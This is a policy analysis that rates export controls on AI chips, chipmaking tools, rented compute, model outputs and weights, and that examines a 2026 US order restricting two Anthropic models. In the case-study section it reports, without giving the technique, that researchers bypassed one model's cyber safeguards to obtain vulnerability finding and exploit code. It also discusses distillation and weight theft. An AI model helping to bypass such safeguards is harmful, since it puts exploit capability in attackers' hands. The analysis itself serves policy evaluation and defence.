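The verdicts below are for a government that wants to keep a lead in training.

| Input | Full denial | Delay | Raising costs | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Fails | Passes | Passes only if buyers cut back | Passes |
| Chipmaking tools | Passes for the scarcest tools | Passes | Fails | Passes |
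| Rented compute | Passes only for large, known customers | Passes | Passes only if buyers cut back | Passes |
| Model outputs | Fails | Passes | Passes if copying takes many answers | Fails |
| Model weights | Passes while the model is ahead | Passes only through full denial | Fails | Fails |

### Chips

Full denial isn't achievable for chips, since smugglers have already brought hundreds of thousands of them into China. Degradation makes more sense as an aim, because frontier training needs large numbers of chips. Chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon made up 96 percent of AI computing capacity in the last quarter of 2025, according to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, so American controls can withhold a lot of computing capacity even if some chips leak. Analysts can count a country's chips in H100-equivalents and compare the total with what its companies would probably have bought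 without the controls. Delay also makes sense, because analysts can convert the shortfall into months, although the result also depends on how fast compute is growing.

Raising the cost of chips is the easiest aim to measure, because dealers quote prices in both countries. But higher prices slow training only if labs respond by buying fewer chips.

Chips also wear out and become outdated, so the benefit of a leak fades. If smugglers bring in 300,000 chips a year and each stays useful for four years, the target's stock of useful smuggled chips levels off at 1.2 million. If better enforcement then halves the flow, the stock falls to 600,000 within four years, even if no smuggled chips are recovered.

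Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) objects that chips are no longer a lasting chokepoint, because developers increasingly improve their models through better algorithms. But better algorithms mainly undermine controls meant to hold a country below a fixed level of capability, not those meant to keep a lead over it.

### Checking where chips are

Governments can change the leakage rate. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), chip controls rely on officials being able to verify who uses a chip after its sale and detect diversion through third countries, but the controls do not give officials either ability.

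In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe ten checks that could be ready in about a year. They rate three ways of checking location as highly effective. Inspectors can visit a data centre and compare serial numbers with export records, though this is expensive. Officials can ask a buyer at short notice to return a randomly chosen chip. A trusted server can also send the chip a signal and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most about 1,000 kilometres away.

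The timing check is cheap and works almost continuously, but it reveals little about chips in transit or in a warehouse. Avellar and Grunewald would use it on many chips and send inspectors where something looks wrong. They would also give much of the work to exporters and private auditors, because the Bureau of Industry and Security would have a small budget even if Congress granted the $450 million requested for 2027. Smugglers could evade any of these checks, but each can make evasion more expensive. The Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee has approved, would require companies to verify that AI chips remain in authorised locations.

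Location checks would also make it easier to measure whether the aims for chips are being met. Epoch AI had to guess the share of smuggling that investigators detect. If auditors instead checked 1,000 randomly chosen chips among those exported to a country and couldn't account for 30, they could estimate the leakage rate at about 3 percent, with a margin of error of roughly one percentage point. The estimate would not cover chips that disappeared before the checks began.

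A barred customer can also use a chip that is at the location listed in its export papers. Avellar and Grunewald therefore add checks on buyers' owners and audits of the computing capacity that cloud companies provide.

### Chipmaking tools

A chip factory needs far fewer machines than an AI company needs chips, so stopping every sale of machines is more realistic than stopping every sale of chips. If each attempt to evade the controls has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance of stopping all of them is 82 percent for 20 attempts and 0.7 percent for 500. Few governments have to cooperate, because the United States, Europe and Japan account for 89 percent of the value added in chipmaking equipment, according to American Action Forum. Full denial therefore makes sense for the scarcest tools, such as the lithography machines that only ASML sells, but not for simpler tools that China already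 makes.

Suppose a production line could make 100,000 chips a year for ten years but can't run without a particular machine. Blocking that machine keeps as much computing power from the target as stopping a million smuggled chips of the same kind. A machine that leaks still needs spare parts and skilled engineers, so its maker can limit its output by refusing to service it.

Degradation and delay also make sense as aims, but over years, because factories take a long time to build and equip. Analysts can measure how many working chips Chinese factories produce, but it is much harder to estimate how many they would have produced with foreign tools, partly because the evidence conflicts on whether controls sped up Chinese toolmakers. Raising costs does not make sense as an aim, because a government that wants its own chip industry can subsidise the higher price, and that price gives local toolmakers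 more reason to compete.

H.R. 8170, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), would require a list of "key chokepoint" tools and facilities within 90 days and yearly updates for five years. It also calls for closer alignment with allies' controls. A short list would help inspectors, because full denial is possible only for the few tools that have no substitute.

### Rented compute

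When a lab rents compute, the provider keeps the chips and can end the lab's access in minutes. The provider also records how much each customer uses, which makes rented compute the easiest input to measure. Delay and degradation are both sensible aims here. A lab that loses access two-thirds of the way through a training run may keep its saved progress, but it has to find compute for the remaining third elsewhere.

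Full denial can work only against large customers. A provider will notice a contract for 10,000 chips, but it can't investigate everyone who rents eight. The November 2026 rule reflects this limit by requiring a licence only above the equivalent of about 760 H100s. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) note in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the AI Diffusion Rule's control on weights covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Running at 40 percent of their top speed, 760 H100s would need over ten years to perform that many. The threshold is therefore low enough to obstruct frontier training while still allowing small projects.

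Raising costs passes, as it does for chips, only if customers cut back.

The power to cut off access quickly also gives customers a reason to leave. Woodward and Rogoyski compare it with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China then spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems, even though most of Europe was allied with the United States. A government that wants to use rented compute as leverage should therefore expect to have less leverage after each use.

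### Model outputs

A single answer can be dangerous. The national security law site Just Security gives the example of a user in a restricted country who gets an American model to write code for a missile guidance system. But distillation requires many answers, so a provider can hamper it without stopping every query.

Full denial of outputs fails for any model that the public can use. *DistillGuard* (2026), a study of defences against distillation, explains that a provider can't distinguish a distiller's question from an ordinary one. The answers to a few thousand questions, costing tens of dollars, can be enough to train a smaller model that approximates the original. Degradation does little better, since the defences the study tested on a model's answers were generally insufficient to prevent distillation. Altering answers can also make the model worse for paying customers.

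Raising costs is more promising if the copier needs millions of answers, because a provider can limit the volume and close suspicious accounts. Delay passes as well, but how much delay a provider can cause depends on what else the copier can do. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, treats each route to a comparable model as having a constant rate of success. If the routes are independent, their rates add up:

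average wait in years = 1 / (rate 1 + rate 2 + …)

Commey assumes a baseline total rate of 0.95 a year for a sophisticated adversary, which means a wait of about 13 months. If the adversary's own research contributes 0.45 to that rate, distillation 0.4 and theft 0.1, then stopping distillation adds about nine months to the wait, while stopping theft adds only about six weeks. Stopping both adds 14 months.

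### Model weights

Full denial is the only aim that makes sense for a model's weights, because a thief who steals one copy can make more. Degradation fails because a copy works as well as the original. Making theft harder is useful only if it prevents the theft altogether.

Full denial of model weights to a capable state is hard to achieve and to verify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, but warned that AI companies' security may be insufficient against sophisticated attackers. This is weak evidence that no theft has occurred, because copying a file leaves the original in place and the owner may never notice. A licence requirement does little to stop a thief, so denial depends mostly on the companies' own security.

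Keeping a model's weights secret is easier than it looks because secrecy matters most while the model is ahead. Since January 2026, the best models with publicly available weights have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. If a company faces a constant theft rate of 0.2 a year, it has a 94 percent chance of keeping its weights secret for four months but only a 37 percent chance for five years. So full denial makes sense as an aim for a limited time, and it achieves a delay.

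Once weights are public, nobody can withdraw them. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this to American export controls on strong encryption in the 1990s. Researchers and programmers spread the methods through papers and free software, and by 2000 the government had largely given up the restrictions.

### The control on Mythos and Fable

In June 2026 the US government tried to control access to a running model. Anthropic had released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

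On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). It couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

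iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that the stated aim was to keep the models from military intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries of concern. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it had tested could produce the same exploit, including much weaker ones and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic stood to benefit from this finding, but more than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter supporting its position.

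The legal basis was also new. The Commerce Department had long advised companies that remote use of software was not an export (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). The House had passed a bill in January to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

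Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that on 26 June Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of approved organisations from the Mythos requirement, but kept the restrictions on Fable. He withdrew the whole control on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

Full denial was clearly achievable for these two models, since Anthropic shut them down within hours. But if other models could produce the same exploit, the order denied adversaries almost nothing that the Amazon report had revealed. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* argued that the order could provide "friction and time" at best, because Chinese labs released strong open models that same week.

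The case for restricting the most advanced cyber capabilities is stronger. In July, British and American government testers tried Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, on 41 recent software vulnerabilities. The most serious outcome was running code of the model's choice, which Kimi K3 never did and the best closed models did 20 times on average. Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the best closed models. The testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, so ordinary users would not have had access to those models' full capability. Keeping such abilities from a hostile intelligence service would be useful, but Anthropic already limited Mythos to selected partners, and the order on Fable lasted only 18 days.

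The order makes more sense as pressure to repair a safeguard. According to Sacks, the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic had refused. During the shutdown, the company trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, though it also blocks more harmless requests than before. Lutnick then lifted the restrictions based on the "diversion risks now presented", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Repairing the safeguard was achievable and easy to measure, but the letter had not stated it as the aim.

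Officials may also have acted because they feared that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and could distil it, according to a single-source report in Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent*. A shutdown would have stopped further copying, but the group would have kept whatever it had already collected.

### How the purpose changes the answer

| Input | Keeping a lead in training | Limiting wide deployment | Denying one dangerous capability |
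|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Degradation or delay | Degradation | No aim passes |
| Chipmaking tools | Degradation or delay; full denial for the scarcest | Degradation; full denial for the scarcest | No aim passes |
| Rented compute | Degradation or delay | Degradation | No aim passes |
| Model outputs | Delay | No aim passes | Delay, until a substitute exists |
| Model weights | Full denial while the model is ahead | Full denial, but only as a supplement | Full denial, until a substitute exists |

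Wide deployment requires chips every day, for every user. A country with half as many chips can serve roughly half as many people with the same model, even if that model is a perfect copy of an American one. Degradation is therefore the best aim for chip controls meant to limit deployment, and controls on chipmaking tools keep domestic factories from replacing the missing chips. Restricting American models' outputs may have the opposite effect, because it leaves more customers for Chinese models.

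Compute controls can't deny China a particular dangerous capability if that capability needs little compute. China had about 1.86 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If controls had cut that by 99 percent, it would still have had more than 18,000. Running a finished model takes far fewer. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1,400 gigabytes at half a byte each, so they fit in the roughly 2,300 gigabytes of memory on a single eight-chip B300 server. If an open model of that size has the dangerous capability, chip controls are too late to keep it from China.

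Only restrictions on weights and access can help here, and only until another developer matches the model. Epoch AI found that the gap between American and Chinese models has ranged from four to 14 months since 2023, so the restrictions may not help for long. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue in Lawfare that export controls can't stop the spread of frontier AI at all. If so, a temporary restriction is useful mainly for giving defenders time to prepare.

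Commey's model helps to estimate how likely they are to succeed. Suppose selected defenders get a model first and the developer releases it to everyone after τ years. Defenders put their protections in place at an average rate of μ a year, and adversaries find a substitute at a rate of λ. The chance that a defender finishes before both the public release and the adversary's success is:

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

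With a six-month head start and Commey's baseline of λ = 0.95, the chance is 74 percent if defenders need three months on average (μ = 4) and 32 percent if they need a year (μ = 1). A control that also cuts off defenders reduces both μ and the chance to zero for as long as it lasts. The first version of the June order cut off defenders, a serious flaw that the exemptions of 26 June partly corrected.

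### The proposed Semiconductor Controls Effectiveness Act

Congress has considered requiring an official evaluation of the chip controls. Representatives Greg Stanton, a Democrat, and Darrell Issa, a Republican, introduced the *Semiconductor Controls Effectiveness Act of 2026* in April. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 43–0 a week later, according to the bill tracker LegiList (2026). In June, Stanton proposed adding the same reporting requirement to a larger bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

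The act would give the State Department's intelligence bureau 360 days to publish a report on every American control on chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China. For each one, the bureau would have to give the original goal, say whether allies have joined, and judge whether the control has met its stated national security objective. It would also have to assess the effects on:

- China's military, intelligence and surveillance capabilities
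- its ability to develop, make and buy advanced chips
- its chip industry's revenue and global market share
- its AI capabilities, including computing capacity and model usage
- American companies' revenue and market share, and whether any lost sales went to allied or Chinese companies
- American technological leadership in the long term.

The act's best feature is that it starts from a control's original goal, so officials must compare the control with its purpose. Separating computing capacity from model usage would help them distinguish a lead in training from wide deployment. But a goal such as protecting national security is too vague to test, and the act doesn't require anyone to say whether a control was meant to deny, delay, raise costs or degrade, or by how much.

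The act is weaker on measurement. It calls for quantitative evidence where practicable but doesn't require an estimate of what would have happened without each control. Market share is an unreliable substitute for that estimate, as it was for Chinese chipmaking tools. Judging each control separately could also mislead when controls reinforce one another, as limits on smuggling and renting do.

The largest omission is leakage. The bureau would have to report whether comparable goods are available from other countries and recommend ways to close loopholes, but it wouldn't have to estimate how many controlled chips reach China or how much compute Chinese companies rent. Without those figures, readers couldn't tell whether a control failed because its aim was unachievable or because nobody enforced it. A single report also can't show whether leakage is rising or falling. The inventory covers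 chips and chipmaking equipment, so it would leave out model weights and outputs.

Congress could fix much of this by requiring officials to state each aim in a form analysts can check. For example, officials might forecast that Chinese companies will have 8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027 without a control and 4 million with it, assuming smugglers bring in no more than 400,000. If compute doubles every nine months, the control would delay those companies by nine months. If they ended up with 6 million instead, the delay would be less than four months, and a separate count of smuggled chips would help show whether enforcement had fallen short or the original forecast was wrong.
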